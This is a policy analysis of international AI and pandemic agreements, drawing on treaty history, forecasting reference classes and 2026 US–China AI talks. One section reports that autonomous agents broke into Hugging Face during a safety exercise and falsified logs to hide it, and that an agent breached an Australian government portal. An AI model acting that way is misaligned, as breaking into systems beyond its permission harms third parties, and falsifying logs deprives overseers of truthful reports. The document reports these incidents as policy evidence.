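The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans and which damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and in goods containing them. As more countries joined, the market open to non-members shrank, so staying out became more expensive. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. Members have since phased out about 98% of the substances the agreement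 covers.

The depth test gives different results for the Montreal Protocol depending on the country. According to official American estimates, the United States stood to gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, so the treaty required little that was against its interests. China and India had much less reason to give up a cheap chemical, and they joined only after the rich countries had agreed to pay. The side payments and trade restrictions therefore mainly changed the behavior of countries that would otherwise have stayed out.

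The smallpox campaign needed no sanctions. Its main phase cost about $300 million, and every country that stopped vaccinating afterwards saved money. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and donated vaccine, and the United States backed it too, in the middle of the Cold War. Neither could gain an advantage over the other by leaving the disease in circulation. (The Soviet Union later made weapons from the same virus, which did offer an advantage.)

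The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign against malaria in 1955, with much the same membership as during the smallpox campaign, but abandoned the goal of eradication in 1969. The two campaigns differed far more in their biology than in their politics, so good diplomacy alone does not explain the success against smallpox. Smallpox had no animal host, caused an obvious rash, and could be prevented by a vaccine that lasted for years after one dose. Malaria parasites spread through mosquitoes, which became resistant to insecticide.

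The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions but set no limits for China or India. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%, but it could avoid this by leaving, as Canada did. Members put no trade restrictions on outsiders, so a country could stay out, keep selling to members and share whatever climate benefits their cuts produced.

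Kyoto also illustrates the point about depth. Judged by compliance alone, it would be one of the most successful treaties ever. Every country that took full part in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, met its target, some of them by buying credits from others. Russia's target was far above its emissions because its industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. But worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half from 1990 to 2012.

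The Baruch Plan came closest to the kind of agreement that people now propose for superintelligence. It grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American study that proposed putting uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants under the control of an international authority. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on transparency and early warning than on punishment. Before presenting the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, the American representative, Bernard Baruch, added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

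The American plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspection first, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Moscow wanted the bomb banned before any inspections. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan went no further. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in 1949. The plan was revolutionary, as Williams (2005) says, but a government that is behind in a race will rarely accept a deal that could leave it behind for good.

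*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology is frightening enough, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A passage from the paper, reproduced in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, adds that radical proposals get a serious hearing when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics seems to be in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946 and helped get the Baruch Plan onto the agenda, but the Soviet Union was still unwilling to sign it.

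Ohl concludes from his review of such cases that cooperation succeeds when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks and every country gains. The four cases suggest that it also helps if countries that would lose are compensated, if staying out carries a penalty, if there is a cheap alternative to what the agreement restricts, and if cheating brings no decisive advantage. Hoffman and his colleague John-Arne Røttingen proposed a similar list for global health treaties. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* summarises it as incentives that suit the parties' own interests, institutions that promote compliance, and organised supporters with resources. The code, which covers recruiting health workers from abroad, is a discouraging example. Four years after its adoption, most of the informed people whom researchers questioned in four rich countries knew of no significant policy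 change resulting from it.

Four famous cases cannot show which of these conditions matter most, because the Montreal Protocol had nearly all of them and the Baruch Plan had almost none.

### The Pandemic Agreement as a current test

Nobody yet knows how the Pandemic Agreement will turn out, so it can't be selected as an example based on its outcome. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but as of the end of 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

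Countries that join will promise to improve how they prevent, detect and prepare for outbreaks, and to cooperate on research, manufacturing and supplies. Much of this leaves considerable room for national judgement. The most demanding provision is Article 12. As quoted in Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News is a partisan outlet hostile to the agreement, but it also notes that, under Article 22, WHO cannot order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

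Under the agreement, countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences in return for some of the resulting products. Negotiators left the details of this exchange to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Governments can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

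Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reported. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair as seeing significant progress, and lists three more sessions before the new deadline of May 2027. The United States has left WHO.

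The main dispute is over who benefits. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries reply that WHO can't collect vaccines from a company if nobody knows that the company used the data. In September, negotiators were still discussing how to define "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

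This complicates the earlier advice about framework agreements. Like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the Pandemic Agreement had people assigned to fill its gaps and a deadline, but they missed the deadline. The reason may be that negotiators in 1985 postponed a question that more research could answer, while those in 2025 postponed deciding what rich countries would give in return for access to samples, which research can't settle. It is therefore worth checking whether an issue left open in a draft can be resolved by research or has to be negotiated.

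Even a completed agreement would address engineered pandemics only indirectly. Faster detection and more vaccines help whether a virus is natural or engineered, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

### How AI and engineered pandemics compare

In a 2018 research agenda, the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested six conditions that make international agreement on advanced AI more likely. He offered them as conjectures, and the cases above fit them fairly well:

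1. The parties see a strong shared interest in an agreement, and acting alone offers them little.
2. They already trust each other to some extent.
3. They broadly agree on what compliance would consist of.
4. Anyone can check compliance easily, publicly and fast.
5. A party that someone cheats is not in great danger, for example because the cheater needs a long time to gain from it.
6. The other temptations to cheat are small.

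Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. It might do better on the first if governments came to see a grave danger in racing and large benefits in cooperating. He also rated AI somewhat favorably on the second, because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races.

In the eight years since, American restrictions on chip sales and years of open rivalry have damaged trust. Governments are more alarmed, as the revival of US–China talks after Mythos shows, although alarm can also lead a government to race. Dafoe hoped that inventive technology might improve the fourth and fifth conditions, but much of what researchers have proposed is still unbuilt. We should probably raise our estimate for the first condition, lower it for the second, and leave the rest about where he put them.

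The historical cases suggest that a ban on superintelligence would be hard to achieve. Its benefits depend on a forecast that many officials reject, and a successful cheater might gain a decisive advantage. Ordinary AI is a partial substitute, since states could still use it for medicine or industry, but it does not offer the military dominance that makes superintelligence tempting. The situation is much closer to that of the Baruch Plan in 1946 than to that of the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It is better than in 1946 in one respect, because China already builds advanced AI, so a freeze would not preserve an American monopoly the way the Baruch Plan might have.

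Engineered pandemics do better on the first condition, because a virus that spreads worldwide would be a poor weapon for almost any government. They do worse on the fourth, because dangerous work doesn't need a large building. But tractability depends heavily on what the agreement covers. A general ban on biological weapons research requires states to trust each other about secret laboratories. An agreement to screen DNA orders is much closer to the Montreal Protocol, because the checks are fairly cheap, honest customers still get their DNA, and members can restrict trade with countries that stay out.

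*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that states may not need a new treaty to require screening of synthetic nucleic acids. The Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep biological weapons from terrorists, already provide a legal basis, and governments would only have to clarify that it covers screening. The paper still expects consensus to be hard to reach in the current political climate. Attacks that screening prevents also go unnoticed, so nothing keeps attention on the problem the way the ozone hole did for ozone depletion.

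### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster can get a starting probability from how often similar attempts succeeded. The attempts counted as similar are called a reference class. Reasonable people can choose different reference classes, and that choice may affect the estimate more than anything else.

The table compares ten well-known attempts by leading military powers to limit their weapons with the treaties in the 2022 review (using Down To Earth's counts) and with seven campaigns to eradicate a human disease. The ten attempts are the Washington naval treaty (1922), the Geneva disarmament conference (1932–34), the Baruch Plan (1946), the partial nuclear test ban (1963), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the limits on missile defence (1972), the SALT II limits on long-range nuclear weapons (1979), the INF Treaty (1987), the START I cuts to long-range nuclear weapons (1991) and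 the complete test ban (1996). Someone else would pick a slightly different ten. The seven campaigns were against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, Guinea worm and polio.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties in the 2022 review | The treaty's field showed a measurable benefit on average | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| The same, without trade and finance | The same | 0 of 33 |
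| Ten great-power arms limits | The powers signed | 8 of 10 |
| The same | The agreement took effect | 6 of 10 |
| The same | It also held for ten years without a known serious breach and made the powers give up weapons | 3 of 10 |
| Seven eradication campaigns | The disease is gone | 1 of 7 (14%) |

The first two rows are crude because they treat every treaty as typical of its field, and some environmental or security treaties surely did some good. Even so, counting all treaties gives a starting estimate of 38%, leaving out trade treaties gives one near zero, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

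The next three rows show the effect of counting signatures as success. Eight agreements were signed, but SALT II and the complete test ban never took legal effect, and the US Senate rejected the test ban. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological convention and, within ten years of signing the missile defence treaty, began building a radar that violated it. The partial test ban held, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground. That leaves the Washington treaty, the INF Treaty and START I. The strict test slightly underrates SALT II, since both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986 without ratifying it, but it measures what a funder wants to know much better than a signature does.

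Signatures are an even worse guide when governments sign for show. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* points out that some countries ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, perhaps to join an organisation or avoid criticism. Leaders can do the same with AI treaties, because a signing ceremony takes little effort and makes a government look responsible.

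People also tend to forget agreements that were never concluded. If we drop the Geneva conference and the Baruch Plan from the ten attempts, the signing rate rises from 80% to 100%. Even the ten include only attempts that reached serious negotiation. Most weapons never became the subject of a conference, and Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why arms control is so rare. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in four of the limits people have wanted reached formal talks. Then the chance that a limit somebody wants today will pass the strict test is closer to 7.5% (0.25 × 0.3) than to 30%. The lower kind of estimate is the relevant one for an AI treaty proposed before talks on it have begun.

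For a cap on AI training agreed between the United States and China, past arms limits are probably the best reference class. The parties are rivals, the technology has military value, and the 2022 review would not have covered a treaty between only two countries. The 3 in 10 estimate should then come down because AI has so many civilian uses, and perhaps go up a little because so few factories make the chips. For a global treaty on pandemics, the review's treaties outside trade and finance are a better match, and they give a pessimistic estimate. DNA screening has no good reference class. It resembles the Montreal Protocol, but we can't calculate a success rate from that one success without knowing how many similar rules on hazardous products failed. If a proposal looks worthwhile under one reasonable class and hopeless under another, the assessment should report both results, because averaging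 them would hide the disagreement.

The better record of trade treaties is a poor guide to how other treaties with trade penalties will perform. Trade agreements mostly give governments something they already want, access to each other's markets, and a country that cheats can lose that access. Attaching a trade penalty to a limit on AI adds a reason to comply but doesn't make governments want the limit.

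Discussion of AI agreements draws mostly on nuclear history, which is useful for understanding how rivals bargain over a dangerous technology. But in 1946 governments owned the technology, it had almost no commercial use, and its key material was scarce and hard to copy. By contrast, private companies build the most advanced AI, millions of people use it, and a thief can copy a finished model quickly. Governments had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima before they discussed the Baruch Plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide. The nuclear comparison is even weaker for DNA synthesis, which has many suppliers and ordinary customers, and for which the ozone agreement is a more useful precedent.

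## Whether the governments that matter would agree

We can use a reference class to estimate the chance that governments in general will accept a certain kind of limit. For a particular proposal, we can improve that estimate by working out which governments must consent, who inside them can block consent, and how quickly the obstacles could change.

### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith divide the obstacles to a political goal into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule a goal out. Soft constraints, which are economic, institutional or cultural, make success less likely, but people can change them, so a goal that faces only soft constraints is feasible to some degree.

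One measure of an agreement's feasibility is how likely an actor would be to secure it if it tried. This depends heavily on the actor, so it helps to specify which one when calling an agreement feasible. An American president could order officials to set up an incident channel with China this week, and if Xi Jinping were willing, they would probably manage it. A charity that wants the same channel first has to persuade the president, and might fail nineteen times out of twenty.

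Soft constraints also differ in how fast they can change.

| Constraint on an AI agreement | Who could change it | How long that might take |
|---|---|---|
| The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty | Congress and three quarters of the states | Decades, if ever |
| Inspectors have no reliable meter for AI chips | Engineers and chip makers | Five to eight years for wide coverage |
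| Most members of Congress oppose a proposal | Voters, or events that change members' minds | Months to several years |
| The president dislikes AI regulation | The president | Days |

The first two are practically fixed for an agreement meant to start in 2027. The last gets far more press coverage than the others, but it could change before the next summit.

### Whose consent is enough

For each proposal, we can look for the smallest group of governments that would deliver most of the benefit if they agreed and complied. An incident channel needs two governments. A limit on large training runs needs the United States and China. In practice, it also needs the few places that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. DNA screening needs the countries where the large suppliers operate.

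The size of the group matters because any member can refuse. If each government has a 95% chance of agreeing and decides independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 90% for two governments, 60% for ten and 10% for 44. Real governments influence one another, so the chances for large groups are usually better than this, but they still fall as the group grows.

A treaty may enter into force without the countries it needs to be effective. Any 60 countries can bring the Pandemic Agreement into force, for example, but its promise of a share of vaccine production will have little effect if the countries with large manufacturers don't join.

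Each government also has veto points, which are people or bodies that can block a decision. In the United States, how many there are depends on the legal form of the agreement.

| Form | Whose consent it needs in the United States |
|---|---|
| Political understanding, with no legal force | The president |
| Executive agreement | The president, acting within existing powers |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in each house |
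| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present |

An agreement that needs only the US president's consent is the easiest to conclude, but the next president can also drop it most easily, so other governments may offer less in return. China has fewer formal veto points, since its legislature ratifies treaties but does not defy the Communist Party's leaders. Its ministries and armed forces settle their disagreements privately beforehand. Chinese consent may therefore come quickly once Xi wants an agreement, but foreigners will find it hard to predict, and he could withdraw it just as quickly.

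### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, on 24 September 1996. Britain, China and Russia had wanted to be sure it would also bind India, Israel and Pakistan, so the negotiators listed 44 states with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify before the treaty could take effect. This gave each one a veto, including India, which had already said it would not sign.

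Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal with other treaties first. In autumn 1999, after Democrats had demanded a vote, the Republican leadership suddenly scheduled one, with only days for debate. Clinton saw that he would lose and asked for a delay, as did 62 senators in a letter, but the vote went ahead on 13 October. The treaty got 48 of the 67 votes it needed.

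Even after Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opponents still doubted that monitors could detect very small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing.

More than 170 countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it has never taken legal effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

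The signatures had some value. In the quarter century after 1998, only North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, though it is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because the United States and Russia had already stopped testing before they signed. But American consent legally required the Senate's approval as well as Clinton's signature. The Senate rejected the treaty, and the United States had still not ratified it a quarter century later. A signature is therefore more useful as a prompt to find out who still has to agree and what they are likely to object to than as evidence of consent.

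### How events open windows

Soft constraints sometimes change all at once. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain such changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on several years of interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams: problems, which gain or lose attention; policies, which specialists often work on for years before anyone in power is interested; and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a crisis or a change of government lets someone attach a prepared policy to a problem that politicians now want to solve.

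Officials in a hurry rarely design a policy from scratch, so ideas that specialists have already worked out have a large advantage. Opportunities to change policy also end when attention moves on, sympathetic officials leave, or people decide they have dealt with the problem.

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is a good example of this. By that September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could send radiation across borders. They moved this fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, which the drafters made binding. The accident did much less to produce rules on how governments should run their power stations. A convention on reactor safety took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

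Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a policy passes than before, because we can always say afterwards that a window was open. A claim about a window is useful to a funder only if it specifies which policy the window is open for and who could now approve it.

### What the September texts contain

The agreement on an incident channel and a dialogue resulted from Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents. Each government describes the arrangement in about three sentences.

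According to Berkowitz, the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, since everyone knows that both terms mean AI. It would matter a lot in a treaty, because a ban on "super intelligence" in the White House's sense would cover all AI, including translation apps.

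China and the United States have at least named the people in charge of their AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent lead it as part of their regular trade consultations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States at the earlier official talks, which began in Geneva in 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they treated the talks mainly as a way to manage risk, while China saw them more as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations.

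Putting the trade negotiators in charge gives the dialogue leaders who can reach their presidents, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended keeping export controls out of the AI talks. It also recommended that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, citing the Geneva meeting, which had stalled.

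The texts do not define an incident, and three specialists gave VOA different answers about what might count. Triolo suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would include unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

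These differences would determine which incidents one government had to tell the other about. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal. Under Triolo's rule, Washington would not have to tell Beijing, because the portal was in neither country. Under Chan's, the answer would depend on how much harm the agent did. Sisson's would probably cover the incident if the agent was part of a research exercise. Only Sisson's would cover a deliberate attack by criminals using a Chinese model.

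It is also unclear what the governments would share. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He had earlier said that later talks could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government has promised to share anything specific. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

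We don't know whether the November session took place. The presidents were supposed to work out details of the channel when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Reuters and VOA reported on the results of that meeting but mentioned neither a separate session of the dialogue nor any agreed details.

Counting announcements could also make progress look faster than it was, because several announcements can describe the same step. In May, Beijing confirmed a formal AI dialogue, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported. In September, the governments "established" the same dialogue. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place during trade talks that month, while Yeni Şafak expected it in November. These announcements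 all concern one dialogue, which had met perhaps once.

People often mistake a communiqué for a commitment in this way. When a government makes a commitment, the other side can later say that the government broke it. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank and Washington said nothing, Beijing could complain, but it could not point to a sentence in the September texts that required a call.

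### Three messages from Shenzhen

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. He then said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything that stifled the technology. Xi asked leaders there to deepen cooperation on AI, without giving details. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk".

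Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations can rent in foreign data centres. The day after the meeting, Bessent reported the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

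China's published account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described, but only the US government is known to have described the military agreement in public, in a television interview.

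Trump's speech was a poor guide to what Washington would accept, even that week, when his own Treasury secretary praised a new understanding with China. His earlier remarks were no better. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails, but he agreed to the incident channel during the same visit. In early 2025, Sullivan found that the incoming administration had shown little interest in talking to China about AI.

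The speech should also be taken seriously. The administration has consistently opposed international bodies that might constrain American companies, and has been much more willing to accept bilateral arrangements that leave the companies alone. That pattern is a better guide than any single remark. It suggests that a proposal for an international regulator has almost no chance under this president, while a proposal for American and Chinese engineers to compare testing methods has a reasonable one. A bilateral limit on training lies between the two, and Trump's words are not much help in judging its chances. The chip controls are somewhat better evidence, because they show that the government still expects to gain from being ahead.

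Domestic politics could also change. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that the Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. One representative's position is weak evidence of how a majority would vote. Congress cannot make a president negotiate with China, but it can fund research on verification and require companies to report incidents.

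### What the United Nations and the AI summits can do

China says it would prefer to work through the UN. Its foreign ministry called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and the talks with Washington an important pathway, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that in October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, proposed that China and the United States jointly discuss rules that would apply worldwide.

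We can't tell from such statements how much China would accept. A government that expects its rival to block a rule can support it without expecting to be bound by it, much as the Soviet Union could call for a ban on atomic bombs in 1946, when only the United States had them. We would learn more from China's response to an American offer to accept one specific limit than from years of speeches, but the United States has not made such an offer.

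In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals. They publish a yearly report on the evidence but must not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and other interested parties, and its chairs publish a summary. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre, demand information from a company or bind a state. The United States has objected to the panel, and in September 2025 a White House adviser told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

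The General Assembly could create these bodies despite American objections because the bodies have no power over American companies. A UN body that could stop a training run in Texas would need American consent. The panel may still be useful if it can persuade officials in several governments that a danger is real, which could change what those governments think they have to gain from restraint. The UN's climate panel did something like this before the 1992 climate convention, though governments had asked for its findings and expected to use them.

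The AI summits have no permanent organisation or legal powers. Each host sets its own agenda, so the focus moved from extreme risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 to investment and access in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. At Bletchley, the United States and China signed the same declaration on AI risks. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, which is probably the most concrete result so far. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding statement. For a funder, a summit is mainly useful as a deadline, which can get ministers to announce something officials have already prepared.

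### What the incidents of 2026 made possible

In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites. The breach of the Australian portal came to light later. These events made one danger much easier to explain to politicians, because a system had escaped control and damaged someone else's property without anyone ordering it to.

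In Kingdon's terms, the problem was now visible. The next table compares how well several policies fitted it.

| Policy | Would it address such incidents? | Was a version ready? | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | It would warn the other side | Yes, officials were already exploring one | Two presidents |
| National duty to report incidents | It would tell governments what happened | Yes, California had adopted a version in 2025 | Congress and the president in the US, the leadership in China |
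| Rules for isolating agents during tests | Yes, directly | In part | The companies, or a national regulator |
| Cap on training runs | Only by slowing the development of more capable agents | Yes, in draft treaties | The United States and China at least |
| Global regulator | Possibly | Only in outline | Many states, including the United States |

The governments adopted the first of these, the hotline, within about ten weeks, and it needed the fewest people to agree. Officials had begun exploring a hotline by May, so the July incident can't have started the idea. The incident may have helped the idea survive until September or given officials an agreed example of an "incident". Track II talks may also have helped prepare for the hotline.

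Requiring companies to report incidents looks like the best remaining use of the window. It responds directly to what happened, and, as Triolo said of the channel, neither government can warn the other about an incident that a company has not disclosed. It also requires no agreement between rivals, since China could adopt its own rule while Congress debated an American one. An incident channel would become more useful as each country adopted its rule.

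The evidence is much weaker for a cap on training. People who already fear superintelligence will see the July break-in as an early warning, but others can reasonably see it as a badly isolated test that calls for better isolation. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" at the end of that month asked only for tools that could make a later slowdown possible, and the political window may be wide enough for that request. A worse incident could increase support for a cap, while a year without further incidents could reduce it. The channel might also help to close the window if politicians decide that they have now dealt with rogue agents.

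### A first step or the limit

Optimists think small agreements between rivals lead to larger ones. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a similar view among analysts of the September summit, who valued its working groups more than its results. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and which words the other side uses, and both would help them negotiate about something harder.

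Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that September's results may already be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. The United States is ahead in AI and wants to stay there, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit. If he is right, the governments agreed to the channel only because it requires so little of them.

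Cold War history can support either reading. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on missiles. But the same negotiators worked on the 1971 agreement and the missile limits at once, so a general improvement in relations may have produced both. The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in 1998 under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea, but it has not led to arms control in nearly three decades.

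Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses that maritime agreement as a model for a permanent AI dialogue, and finds that such arrangements can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, it also suspended a military hotline over the visit, and the two sides agreed to restore the line in November 2023 but then used it only a little. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a favour that it can withdraw, which is a poor basis for an emergency channel. New talks on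 military crisis communication, held in Washington on 2–3 November 2026, may improve on this.

If a government took a step that had a real downside for itself, that would help show which of the two readings is right. More meetings would not, because they would be expected under either one. The most informative step would be for one side to report an embarrassing incident of its own before the other side found out. Outsiders might never hear of such a report, though, so it is better to watch for public steps: a published threshold for notification, a named office with technical staff, and national rules that require companies to report.

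Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start at 50% for each reading. If small steps do lead to larger ones, we might give a 60% chance that both governments publish a threshold and adopt reporting rules within a year. If September was close to the limit, we might give 10%. Seeing both steps happen would raise the probability of the first reading to about 86% (0.30 out of 0.35). If the year passed without both, it would fall to about 31% (0.20 out of 0.65). The second result is weaker evidence because sincere governments can also be slow.

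How the dialogue copes with disputes also matters. The presidents still met three days after the new chip controls, which was a mild test. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the main business was likely to be tariffs. If both governments put the military understanding in writing there, in the same words, that would be a modest sign of progress. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which will be a harder test. The officials who run the AI dialogue also negotiate the tariffs, so if the truce collapsed and they still sent engineers to agree on a threshold, McGuire's reading would look considerably less likely.

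## What an outside funder, researcher or advocate can change

Any engineers who agreed on such a threshold would work for their governments, and no foundation can order them to meet. An outsider makes a difference only by changing the chance of an agreement, its timing or its content. Content is often the easiest to change, because officials who want an agreement rarely have time to work out the details. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in unofficial talks with China, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government have little time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outside experts.

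Outsiders have six main levers, and each depends on a further step that somebody else has to take.

| Lever | What the money buys | What somebody else must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy drafting | Lawyers and specialists who write a usable text | An official or legislator adopts it |
| Technical work on verification | Devices, and attempts to cheat them | Governments trust the results enough to accept a limit |
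| Track II dialogue | Private meetings between experts from rival countries | Participants brief officials who can act on what they hear |
| Advocacy and public campaigns | Lobbyists, organisers and publicity | Politicians decide that acting is worth the trouble |
| Placing skilled people in government | Training and fellowships | Their superiors give them relevant work and listen to them |
| Support for treaty bodies | Staff, equipment or a reserve fund | Member states let the body use it |

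Grant applicants usually describe the middle column in detail because it is the part they control, but a funder learns more by asking about the last column.

Technical work can show that access governments thought impossible is possible. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that scientists from each country would monitor the other's main nuclear test site. By July, privately funded American seismologists were recording near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, although Moscow had resisted foreign monitors for decades. But Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests the year before and wanted the world to believe him, so the scientists probably gave him a convenient way to do what he already wanted.

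The effects of gifts to treaty bodies are sometimes easier to trace. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million, through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, towards a reserve of reactor fuel under the control of the IAEA. Countries that could count on the reserve would have less reason to enrich uranium themselves. Governments met Buffett's condition that they contribute another $100 million, and the reserve has held fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019. His money very likely made the reserve possible, or at least brought it about sooner. But there is little sign that any country has given up enrichment because of it. A donor could also offer to pay for more staff at the Biological Weapons Convention's four-person support unit, but the unit would still have no inspectors unless the members agreed by consensus to add them.

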